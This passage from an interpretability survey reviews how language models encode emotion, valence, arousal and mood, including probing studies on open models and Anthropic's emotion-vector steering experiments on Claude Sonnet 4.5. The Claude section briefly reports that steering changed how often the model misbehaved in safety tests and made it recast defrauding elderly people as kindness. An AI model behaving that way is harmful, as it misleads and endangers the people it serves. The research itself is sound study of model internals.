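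| Difference between the two versions | First detected | Approximate tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | Step 1,000 | 2 billion |
| A positive or negative adjective ("excellent" or "terrible") | Step 2,000 | 4 billion |
| Moral meaning that depends on several words | Step 5,000 | 11 billion |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | Step 6,000 | 13 billion |

Sentiment therefore became decodable after less than 0.5% as much text as Crystal had been trained on when steering towards anger began to work. The two results don't conflict, because they come from different models and concern different properties, and a probe only has to detect a difference that is already there.

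The sentiment test is easy, though, because only the adjective changes, so a probe can succeed without any information from the context. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) cites research by Hollis and Westbury which found that valence, but not arousal, is among the main dimensions of variation even in simple models that assign each word one fixed vector.

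Reblitz-Richardson's test of moral meaning is a much better template for research on mood. In one pair of sentences, a woman lies to her parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother. A classifier based on word counts was right 63% of the time on such sentences, so the words alone carry some information about the moral meaning. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the crucial words. Probes on OLMo-2's activations also worked on the fourth type. The same test with gloomy and cheerful passages would show whether a probe had found a general feature for mood or only a list of sad words.

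Accuracy soon stopped being informative. The probe for morally loaded words averaged about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and barely changed over the next 32,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much random noise each layer's activations could tolerate before a probe failed. Late layers seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times as large. After correction for size, late layers were about twice as robust. The alignment score defined by She et al. does not correct for activation size, so larger activations may partly explain why the score was highest in the upper layers.

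The kinds of features a model uses can also change after its accuracy levels off. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary of features for several checkpoints. They then estimated how much each feature mattered to the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. In a Pythia model, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. At 1 billion tokens, many important features detected particular strings, such as "-ans" or the word "woman". By 4 billion, one feature detected plural nouns that refer to people. Broader grammatical features kept developing long afterwards.

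Bayazit and colleagues tested only grammar. If emotion features develop the same way, a model might first learn separate features for "furious" and "weeping", and only later one that responds to a mood implied by a detail such as an unused cup. OLMo-2 learned morally loaded words before moral meaning that depends on several words, which is consistent with this order, but nobody has yet shown it for mood.

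He et al. found that a model can represent a property before its output reflects it. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". At step 512 of training, a probe on the largest Pythia model they tested could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was no better than chance. Together with the Crystal results, this suggests that a property first becomes decodable, then shows in what the model writes, and finally responds to steering. The evidence for the first step comes from grammar and for the last from anger, so confirming the sequence would require measuring all three for one emotion at the same checkpoints.

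### The amount of text and the number of labels

Within one training run, the number of updates rises with the amount of text, and the learning rate usually changes too. Training separate models on different amounts of text better isolates the effect of the amount. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), an early example, probed 12 versions of RoBERTa trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. It compared them with the public version, trained on about 30 billion words, and with untrained networks.

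*How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) used the same 12 models. More text generally helped on practical language tasks, but on three of six sets of grammar tests, the models trained on less text did as well or better. These experiments are of limited use for studying affect because they focused on grammar and general language understanding, and because RoBERTa isn't a next-token model.

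For next-token models, the nearest equivalent is Denk's experiment with product reviews. At about 80 words per review, her smallest collection had 16 million words and her largest about 1.6 billion. The next table puts her results beside others on roughly the same scale:

| Text read | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million words | Denk's byte-level network | No sentiment unit |
| 160 million to 1.6 billion words | Denk's byte-level networks | Sentiment results improve with more text |
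| 4 billion tokens | OLMo-2 | A probe can separate positive and negative adjectives |
| 12 billion tokens | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' 610-million-weight model | 87.1% on sentiment after fine-tuning |
| 790 billion tokens | Crystal | Anger direction starts to rise above noise |
| 975 billion tokens | Crystal | Steering towards anger takes hold |

The largest amount of text is about 60,000 times the smallest, and most of that range comes from differences in measurement. Billions of words seem to be enough for a model to learn the sentiment of single sentences, and may be far more than enough when the text is mostly opinion. The Crystal figures don't show that learning anger takes hundreds of times as much text as learning sentiment. The models also differ in size, which could matter independently. Zhang and Zhong report that the arrangement of emotions in the activations becomes sharper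 in larger models.

The kind of training text can affect a model's representations in ways that probe accuracy doesn't measure. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned models on moral stories, on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on ordinary text without a moral theme. Probe accuracy peaked at 74% or 75% in all three cases, but after training on bare statements, the probes failed at lower noise levels in more of the layers. If the same is true of emotion, training on novels and training on sentences like "I am sad" could produce equal probe accuracy but quite different representations.

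The number of labels a researcher needs to find the feature afterwards is separate from these quantities. Khan and colleagues used 7,417 Reddit comments, each labelled with a single emotion, to find eight directions in models whose weights stayed fixed. Reblitz-Richardson used 210 pairs of sentences for sentiment, and the byte-level network of 2017 needed as few as 11 labelled sentences to match an earlier system. The models were already trained by then, and the labels only helped researchers interpret the activations.

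The amount of pretraining affects how many labeled examples a probe needs. At an early checkpoint, a probe might need thousands to learn to combine many weak clues that a text is gloomy. At a later checkpoint, ten might be enough because the model already combines those clues. With 10,000 examples, the probe could be equally accurate at both checkpoints, which would hide the model's progress. Researchers could detect that progress by testing every checkpoint with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and plotting a separate accuracy curve for each number.

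## Valence, arousal and named emotions in open-weight models

To find out which affective property a model represents best, a researcher should test all of them on the same activations, with the same texts and the same kind of probe. The 2022 study of single words by Zhang and colleagues meets this standard. Besides BERT, they tested GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. These are the accuracies of their linear classifiers on a broad set of words and on 130 emotional ones, such as "envy" and "enjoyment":

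| Word vectors | Words tested | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Broad set | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| GloVe | Emotional | 84% | 74% | 75% |
| BERT, bare words | Broad set | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| BERT, bare words | Emotional | 93% | 85% | 82% |
| BERT, words in film reviews | Broad set | 85% | 77% | 85% |
| BERT, words in film reviews | Emotional | 95% | 88% | 90% |

Valence ranks first or ties for first in every row, but its lead is often small. The eight-point gap between valence and arousal for bare emotional words in BERT amounts to about ten words.

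The two main axes of variation in GloVe had correlations of up to 0.32 with dominance, 0.24 with arousal and 0.12 with valence. By this measure, valence was the least prominent of the three properties, although it was the easiest to decode from GloVe.

### Why arousal scores lower

In recent models, valence is prominent and easy to decode. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Reddit comments for each of 27 emotion labels, then subtracted the average for neutral comments. The first principal component of the resulting 27 vectors correlated with valence at 0.89, whereas no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. A weighted sum of several components reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, so information about arousal is present but more spread out across components than information about valence.

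Those last two correlations are probably too high. An unpenalised sum of ten components fitted to only 27 points would have a correlation of about 0.6 even with random ratings. A test on 44,728 separate words avoids this problem, and it gave correlations of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. But single words are a poor test of arousal because it depends on context. For example, "run" is calmer in a sentence about a tap than in one about a bear.

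The choice of texts also affects the results for arousal much more than those for valence. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, using stories by Gemma instead of stories by the fully open Apertus-8B raised the best correlation for arousal from 0.17 to 0.45 in Apertus and from 0.21 to 0.41 in Gemma-4-E4B. The best correlation for valence rose by only 0.04 in each model, to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma.

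### A V-shaped map of emotions

Linear methods may also underestimate arousal because of how it depends on valence. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) studied how Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct represent emotions. They asked each model to label Reddit comments with emotions from a shuffled list and kept the comments it labelled correctly. For every pair of emotions, they trained a probe to distinguish the two from the model's activations and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then placed the emotions on a two-dimensional map that matched these distances as closely as possible.

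To compare a map with human ratings of valence and arousal, they rotated and rescaled it to fit the ratings, then repeated the fit with the emotion names shuffled. The real names fitted significantly better in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80. Chance alone would produce about two, two and four such layers. (Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so these aren't 36 independent successes.)

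The maps looked like a V, with neutral at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Human ratings have a similar shape, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to be arousing. In an invented example, anger has a valence of −1 and an arousal of 1, neutral is 0 on both, and joy is 1 on both. The straight line from anger to joy has length 2, but the route through neutral has length 2.83, which is 1.41 times as long.

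Choi and Weber estimated such detours with Isomap, which measures the distance between two points along a path through neighbouring points. For the middle 80% of pairs, the ratio of the detour to the straight line ranged from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. No route can be shorter than a straight line, so the ratios below 1 show how rough the estimates are. Maps that allowed for the curvature preserved near neighbours noticeably better than flat maps only when the emotions had to fit on a single line. Choi and Weber call the curvature modest and consider flat maps good enough for most purposes.

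The bend could still matter for arousal. In the three-point example, arousal equals the absolute value of valence, yet the correlation between the two is zero. A linear probe can't recover arousal from the valence direction alone, although a later layer could compute it. Steering results in *Valence-Arousal Subspace* are consistent with this. Steering Llama's text towards pleasantness raised its estimated arousal by 0.49 on a five-point scale, and steering it towards unpleasantness raised arousal by 0.22. Llama also seems to have some separate information about arousal, since steering along the arousal direction raised it by 0.50 and hardly changed valence.

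*Valence-Arousal Subspace* describes its map of emotions as a circle, like the one in a well-known psychological model. Its evidence is the average distance of the emotions from the circle's centre, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio was 4.08 for Llama and 3.13 and 2.76 for two Qwen3 models. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would have a ratio of 2.83, so the Qwen3 results are little evidence of a circle.

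Neither shape describes the full arrangement. If 20 emotions were all equally far apart, an exact map would need 19 equally important dimensions. By a standard measure, Choi and Weber's 20 emotions in Gemma occupied about 17 dimensions. Valence and arousal are the part of this arrangement that psychologists have named, but most emotions also differ in ways that neither scale captures.

### Which layers

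In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed three Llama assistant models for both sentiment and named emotions. Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative worked best in the middle layers, with about 90% accuracy, while probes for six emotions worked best in earlier layers. This is surprising if telling joy from love is harder than telling good from bad. The difference may arise because the two tests used different texts. If a short text states its emotion outright, a probe can succeed as soon as the activations distinguish "scared" from "thrilled", but a review may switch between praise and criticism halfway through.

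*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for ten assistant models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families, with between 1 and 14 billion weights. Tak and colleagues used short descriptions of real events, each written by someone recalling a time they had felt a given emotion. The 13 labels were anger, boredom, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, pride, relief, sadness, shame, surprise, trust and neutral. The researchers prompted each model for the emotion and used a probe to try to identify it from the activations at the prompt's last token.

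Accuracy rose until about the middle layers and then levelled off, around layer 10 of 16 in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Copying attention outputs from one prompt to another changed the model's answer most reliably in layers 9 to 11, which suggests that attention in those layers collects information about the emotion from the description.

The model produces its answer at the last token, so the experiment locates the point at which emotion reaches that token. The words of the description may have carried it much earlier. Tak and colleagues also kept only the descriptions that each model labelled correctly, so a probe that predicts the emotion also predicts the word the model is about to write. A control experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, which is that the middle layers are where the model forms every answer. When they asked the model for the first word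 of each description instead, the final layers mattered most.

Studies using other measures found emotion at other depths. Zhang and Zhong tested five depths and got the best results halfway through LLaMA 3.2-3B and three quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, the main axis of variation among emotions was almost uncorrelated with valence in the first half of Apertus-8B, but the correlation was above 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. With the same stories, the correlation in Gemma-4-E4B peaked early and was near zero by layer 18 of 42. The overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed across those layers, so Gemma probably still represented valence after the correlation fell, but less prominently.

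Model size can also affect how early in the network an emotion's vector favours the emotion's own name as an output. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) measured this in Gemma 2 models. In the models with 2 and 9 billion weights, the typical name was among the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens from layer 0. In the 27-billion-weight model, it did not reach that group until layer 23, halfway through.

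These results don't support a fixed "emotion layer". *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) also describes emotion as distributed across layers. It reports that the structure of emotion is stable across depth and carries over to eight datasets in five languages.

### Who caused the event

Guilt and anger are both unpleasant and can both be intense. In psychology, appraisal theory distinguishes them by people's judgements about an event, such as who caused it. The writers in Tak and colleagues' dataset rated their own events on a range of these appraisals. "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" has the label "pride", with the highest rating for pleasantness and the lowest for another person's responsibility. "A housemate came at me with a knife" has the label "fear" and the opposite ratings.

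Tak and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict each appraisal $a$ from the activations, and took its weights $v_a$ as the appraisal's direction. Appraisals overlap, so they subtracted the part of $v_a$ that the other appraisal directions could reproduce:

$$z_a=(I-P_{-a})\,v_a$$

Here $P_{-a}$ projects a vector onto the span of the other appraisals. They then scaled $z_a$ to a chosen length and added it to the activations at layer 9 of Llama-3.2-1B.

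The answers changed much as the theory predicts. Raising another person's responsibility produced more "anger", and lowering it produced more "guilt". Raising pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride". When Tak and colleagues raised pleasantness and lowered another person's responsibility at once, "pride" became more common and "joy" disappeared. The same changes gave implausible results in early layers and had little effect in late layers.

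This is better evidence of structure than steering towards anger directly, because "someone else did this" isn't itself an emotion. But Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only correlate with the emotions. If the intervention changes the model's judgement of the event, it should also change the model's answer to "Who was responsible?" Asking that question as well as the one about emotion would help distinguish a changed judgement from a push towards the word "anger".

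Emotion and mood also differ in which appraisals help to identify them. In Scherer's definition, a mood often has no apparent cause, so a direction representing who caused an event would be little help in identifying a mood, though pleasantness would still apply. A model could therefore distinguish guilt from anger very well without having learned anything about mood beyond valence.

### How much of emotion is sentiment

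Khan and colleagues tested the overlap between emotion and sentiment in two Qwen2.5 assistant models, with 0.5 and 3 billion weights. Four of their eight emotion directions are positive (joy, love, excitement and gratitude) and four negative (sadness, anger, fear and disgust). They measured how far each text's activations lay along these directions and trained a sentiment classifier on the eight numbers. Its texts were tweets from a collection called TweetEval and film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank:

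| Input to the classifier | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B | Films, 0.5B | Films, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight emotion scores | 88.66% | 90.70% | 81.88% | 79.13% |
| Full activations | 91.70% | 93.46% | 89.11% | 91.28% |
| Random directions | 53.11% | 54.22% | 63.08% | 62.00% |

The emotion scores come within about 3 points of the full activations on tweets, but fall 7 and 12 points short on film reviews. This may be because the emotion directions came from Reddit comments, which are more like tweets than film reviews. Sentiment about films may also depend less on emotion, since a reviewer can admire a grim film.

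Khan and colleagues also computed a sentiment direction from the labelled texts and measured how much of its squared length lies within the space that the emotion directions span. The share ranged from 40.51% to 66.85%, depending on the model, the texts and whether they first removed variation common to neutral comments. For random spaces with the same number of dimensions, the average share was at most about 1%.

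Khan and colleagues then removed the emotion space from the activations while the models classified 600 tweets. Accuracy fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one, compared with 0.78 and 0.46 points when they removed random spaces. But removing the emotion space also changed the activations much more. When they weakened the emotion removal until both changes were equally large, accuracy fell by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than with random removal, or about 14 and 7 tweets. On film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

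This is weak evidence that Qwen judges sentiment through specifically emotional processing. The emotion space contains about half of the sentiment direction, so removing the space also removes that half. Non-emotional directions, such as those for "well made" and "badly made", might overlap with sentiment just as much and do similar damage. Random directions barely overlap with sentiment, so they can't rule this out. A better control would remove non-emotional directions with the same overlap. Another would remove the sentiment direction first, then check whether removing the rest of the emotion space lowers accuracy further.

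The emotion space may still be important despite the small matched effects. To match the size of the random changes, Khan and colleagues could remove only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one, on average. Matched removal is the better test of whether the component's direction matters, but full removal better measures how much accuracy depends on that component.

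### Why scores from different studies don't rank properties

Suppose a classifier can use a model's activations to tell any two emotions apart 90% of the time. If all the emotions are equally distinct and the variation follows a bell curve, the best classifier will be right 71% of the time when choosing among six emotions, 57% among 13 and 44% among 28. A 44% score on 28 emotions can therefore reflect the same underlying separation as a 90% score on positive and negative sentiment, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that the model learned emotions badly.

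Label noise lowers the scores further. If one label in ten is wrong in a test with two classes, a classifier that is always right will score about 90%. Emotion labels are often much less certain. In Tak and colleagues' dataset, human readers of the descriptions agreed with the writer's own label about half the time. The models agreed with it about 40% of the time or more, which is not far below the human rate.

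Differences in class size can distort comparisons between pairs of emotions even after researchers balance each pair. Gemma-2-9B correctly labelled only 101 comments as "realization", but 1,148 as "disapproval" and 1,211 as "amusement". For each pair, Choi and Weber discarded comments from the larger class until both were the same size. A probe for a pair that included "realization" therefore had about 160 training comments, while the probe for "disapproval" and "amusement" had more than 1,800. Probes with more examples tend to be more accurate, and Choi and Weber treated greater accuracy as greater distance, so common emotions could seem further apart than rare ones. They found a similar arrangement when they measured the angles between average activations instead, so this is less of a concern for the overall shape.

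The map also covers only the comments for which the model chose the right emotion, which were 19.4% for Gemma, 13.7% for Mistral and 21.3% for Llama. These comments are probably the easiest ones, with more explicit emotion words than the rest.

### Base models and assistants

Most of these results come from post-trained models, including all ten of Tak and colleagues' models, both of Khan and colleagues' and all three of Di Palma and colleagues'. Choi and Weber's Gemma and Mistral were base models, but their Llama was an assistant model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* points out that when a base model differs from another developer's assistant, the cause could be post-training, the model family or the developer. It proposes comparing base and assistant versions of the same model.

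Hollowell compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. In all six models, the correlation between the main axis of emotion and human ratings of valence was between 0.71 and 0.78. The share of variation the axis accounted for fell as the models got larger, from 31.6% to 26.7% in the base versions and from 31.9% to 27.3% in the assistants. Post-training made almost no difference to either measure, so pretraining seems to be enough to make valence prominent.

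The separation of named emotions is less consistent. Keeman measured it with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones. The score rose from 0.044 in the base version of an 8-billion-weight Llama to 0.091 in the assistant version, but fell from 0.089 to 0.038 in a 9-billion-weight Gemma. All four scores are close to zero, so the emotions overlapped heavily in every version. A researcher who studied only assistants could easily attribute separation to next-token training when post-training had increased it, or miss separation that post-training had reduced.

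## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has the base version of each of its assistant models, so its researchers can check whether a feature existed before post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026. They first looked for a separate direction for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", then studied when each direction was active and what happened when they added it to the activations.

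The paper's list includes "gloomy" and "listless", which Scherer would call moods. But each vector came from stories about a character who has that feeling, so the "gloomy" vector represents a gloomy person, at least to begin with. Whether it also responds to a gloomy setting, such as a kitchen, is a separate question.

### From stories to vectors

Claude wrote the stories itself, each about a paragraph long. It wrote 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in total, under instructions that banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The researchers computed each vector in four steps:

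1. Run each story through Claude and average the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over all 1,200 stories for an emotion $e$, which gives $\bar h_e$.
3. Subtract the average for all 171 emotions.
4. Remove the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues, taking enough of them to account for half of that variation.

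In symbols,

$$v_e=(I-P)\left(\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}\right)$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the directions from the neutral dialogues. Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

Because every topic appears with every emotion, topic mostly cancels out. Eviction notices appear in calm stories as often as in desperate ones, which is the same precaution as including cheerful funerals. Vocabulary is harder to cancel out. In one of the "desperate" stories, a man faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, and describing those events takes particular words even if "desperate" isn't one of them.

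Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well such words alone identify a story's emotion. He used stories that another model had written under the same instructions, for 12 emotions, and represented each story by the average of fixed word vectors, which ignores word order and context. Classifying these averages still gave the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. Classifying the stories correctly is therefore weak evidence that Claude represents anything beyond word associations.

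Sofroniew and colleagues found that the two main axes of their emotion vectors correlate with human ratings of valence (0.81) and arousal (0.66). But they don't find this especially surprising, and they expect that a simple word-vector model might arrange the emotions in a similar way.

### The painkiller prompt

A better test keeps the words almost constant. The researchers gave Claude the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" with doses ranging from safe to dangerous. They measured the vectors' activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before Claude's reply. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't be used to test this kind of prompt.

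The researchers also tested 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. One user is watching the rain with a cup of tea, and another has forgotten a parent's birthday. The vector for the implied emotion generally responded strongly, though here the wording differs between messages, which could explain some of the result. The "loving" vector was active for all 12, presumably because Claude was about to write something kind.

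In a second version of the painkiller message, the user feels "really great", has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and wants more. The early layers show no clear systematic difference at the digit that differs. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, even within the user's message.

The user isn't terrified, so the vector can't simply be tracking the writer's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as an assessment of the situation. That is closer to a reader's reaction, which is how Öhman and Rossi define mood. But calling the result a representation of mood would be a stretch, because the alarm has a definite cause and the message is only two sentences long.

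### Preferences and steering

To find out whether Claude uses the vectors, the researchers wrote descriptions of 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people. Claude chose one activity from every pair, with each pair shown in both orders, and the researchers converted its 4,032 choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Then they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors while it processed the description.

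The activities' Elo scores had a correlation of 0.71 with activation of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with activation of the "hostile" vector. There were plenty of exceptions. Openly admitting uncertainty had the highest score but hardly activated "blissful", and working on something boring activated it fairly strongly despite a low score.

Next, they added a vector at the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that used to win half its comparisons would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences before steering. Steering with some of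 the vectors also changed how often Claude misbehaved in safety tests.

The agreement between prediction and steering is good evidence that the vectors can affect Claude's choices. It is weaker evidence that they normally affect them this much, because the researchers added a very large vector, half as long as the average activation. The unsteered values for "blissful" range from −0.019 to 0.038 across the 64 activities. If these are cosine similarities, as elsewhere in the paper, the added amount was about nine times that whole range.

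The researchers acknowledge that strong steering may also degrade the model's perception of its input. When Claude was steered with the "blissful" vector at the same strength, its description of defrauding elderly people no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening somebody's day. Some of the 212 points could therefore come from Claude misunderstanding the activity it was offered.

Another appendix result illustrates that being able to decode a property at a layer does not mean the model uses it there. The correlations with preference were much the same at every depth, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

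An experiment closer to next-token prediction used the unfinished answer "He feels". Steering with an emotion vector reliably made the matching emotion word more likely and the others less likely. Neither experiment measures how much worse Claude would predict ordinary text without the vector, which is what we would most like to know.

### One emotion at a time

Measured token by token, the emotion vectors were most active at the parts of a story that express the emotion or let a reader infer it, and much less active elsewhere. A lasting tone should produce steady activity instead. The vectors could have captured such a tone, since each is an average over nearly a whole story.

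In conversations too, the emotion vectors evidently switch to whatever emotion is relevant to the text that comes next. The researchers used eight prompts in which the user's feelings differed from those Claude's reply would be likely to express. In one, the user had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a colleague's recommendation. The vectors' values at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with their values at the colon before the reply. The values at the colon were the better predictor of the reply's emotion, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the values at the end of the message.

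This makes it hard to find a vector for what a character feels throughout. The researchers trained a probe for that purpose, the one that did well on test dialogues but failed on ordinary documents. It scored lowest, at 39%, on dialogues in which the speaker discusses a neutral topic without expressing the emotion they feel. These dialogues most resemble a mood that persists while the text is about something else.

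They also computed vectors from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion, hoping to isolate the hidden feeling, but the vectors seem to represent the act of hiding it. The vector for hidden anger, for example, was active where people say they aren't angry. In one test, Claude continued a text about a man called David who has just lost his grandmother. Claude had him admit that he feels lost without her, but when the vector for hidden sadness was added, it had him reply, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone."

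Some context does carry over. In another pair of prompts, a user says they have been married for ten years and that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. Both versions continue with the same fifteen-word sentence about an anniversary party. During that sentence, the early layers hardly differ between the versions, but in late layers the "happy" vector stays higher in the good version. Within the sentence, the difference peaks at "throwing" and continues at a low level through the words about the party. It then becomes large at the colon before the reply.

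This is a small version of the experiment with the brother's flat, in which the same paragraph follows two different openings. It shows that Claude's activations can reflect an earlier emotional context even when the current words are identical. The evidence is limited because the shared text is only one sentence long and the tone is obviously about the marriage.

### How attention could supply a lasting state

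Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude may keep track of emotions without keeping them active, by looking them up when needed. To see how, consider one attention head. At every position $s$ it computes a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$, and at the current position $t$ it also computes a query $q_t$. Its output is a weighted average of the values so far:

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{r\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d}}$$

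where $d$ is the length of the keys. A position gets a large weight if its key matches the current query.

Suppose a story reveals at token 20 that Tom's brother has died. Two hundred tokens later, Tom is laughing at a joke, and then the text continues "On the way home he". If token 20 has a matching score of 5 with the query at "he" and 200 other tokens have a score of 0, token 20 receives $e^5/(e^5+200)$, or 43%, of the weight. The head can then copy the grief stored there into the activations at "he". During the joke, token 20 may also score 0, which would give it about 0.5% of the weight.

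A probe for grief would therefore detect it at token 20 and at "he", but would detect almost none in between. The information remains available throughout, because the model keeps the key and value from token 20 for as long as the story fits in its context.

One experiment fits this account well. The researchers wrote 16 prompts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence refers to both. At a word that refers to one of them, such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion is weakly active in the early layers and more active in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stays weak. The middle layers seem to retrieve the emotion of the person the word refers to.

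The absence of steady activity isn't evidence that a model has no grasp of mood. As the example of the grey morning suggested, a transformer needs the mood only where it affects the next word. It could treat a whole chapter as gloomy in the sense that gloom affects its predictions wherever it's relevant.

Tracking the mood of a text takes more than looking up one fact about one person. When the model reaches "he" and retrieves Tom's grief, the emotion belongs to a character and has a cause. In the kitchen passage, no single token contains the mood, so an attention head would have to combine the clock, the second cup and the running tap, unless an earlier position had already combined them, as commas and full stops seem to do for sentiment in smaller models. None of the experiments on Claude tests whether this happens.

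The researchers do not rule out a lasting state in a form their methods miss, such as a nonlinear one. An easy next step would be to run all 171 vectors over novels and measure how slowly each one changes. If the vectors for "gloomy" and "serene" fade more slowly than those for "furious" and "surprised", even when the story moves from one character to another, they behave more like moods.

### Before and after post-training

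To compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, the researchers applied the vectors from the stories to both models. They gave both a set of neutral questions and a set of emotionally challenging prompts, and measured the vectors at the colon before the reply.

The two models' emotional profiles had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Much of what the vectors measure was therefore present before post-training. The two models also had similar preferences among the 64 activities, except that post-training lowered Claude's preference for the unsafe and misaligned ones.

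Post-training made the vectors for subdued states such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" more active, and those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The overall shift was towards lower valence and lower arousal. For example, when a user calls the model basically perfect, the base version replies that it is flattered, while the post-trained version replies that such praise makes it "a bit uncomfortable".

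The shift was nearly the same on both sets of prompts, with a correlation of 0.90 between the changes, though it was somewhat larger on the challenging ones. A change that hardly depends on the prompt resembles a mood in that nothing in the text causes it. However, the measurement comes from a single token before each reply, so it could equally reflect a general change in how Claude begins its answers. The shift also grows in later layers, where the network prepares its output, which fits that reading.

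A researcher who measured only the finished assistant would have overestimated how gloomy pretraining had made the model, but would have been roughly right about which emotions it can represent.

The researchers use the same vectors for both models, assuming that a direction keeps its meaning through post-training. The similar profiles support this assumption, but the comparison can't detect an emotion that the base model represents along some other direction. A high correlation could also come partly from vectors that give high readings at that colon whatever the prompt.

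### Where the vectors come from

Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the vectors to pretraining. They argue that representing how people feel helps a model predict what they write, since a frustrated customer and a satisfied one phrase things differently. Post-training then teaches the model to write as one particular character, and the model reuses what it learned about characters in general.

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the representations as "likely to be largely inherited from pretraining", but they didn't test this directly, since they didn't vary the pretraining text or the objective. Anthropic's shorter summary of the work lists the inheritance as a finding without qualification, although its discussion says only that the vectors "appear to be largely inherited".

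The comparison with the base model is the most relevant evidence, but dialogues in which both speakers have randomly assigned emotions provide some too. Claude represents the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other speaker's emotion along another, almost unrelated set. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant, and the researchers got nearly the same directions when they replaced those roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2". If post-training had created the vectors, we might expect the assistant to have its own set.

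The base model is an imperfect test case, though. When asked about being retired, it described itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic. Unless the prompt supplied that description, the model's pretraining text must have included material about Anthropic's assistant.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* avoids the problem of borrowed vectors by applying the extraction procedure directly to the base version of Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights. Hollowell found that in the same model family, the main axis of emotion tracked valence about equally well in base and assistant versions, which also suggests that the structure originates in pretraining. But these comparisons can show only that the structure exists after pretraining. Testing whether it comes from predicting people's words would require experiments that change what the model has to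 predict.

### Replications in open models

The vectors have a fairly similar arrangement in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* applied the same method to Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with 9 stories per emotion instead of 1,200. The first axis correlated with valence at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Those two figures are the highest across 31 layers in Apertus and 40 in Gemma, so Gemma's small lead over Claude is not meaningful. The match was weaker for arousal, where both models' correlations were well below Claude's 0.66 even with the better set of stories.

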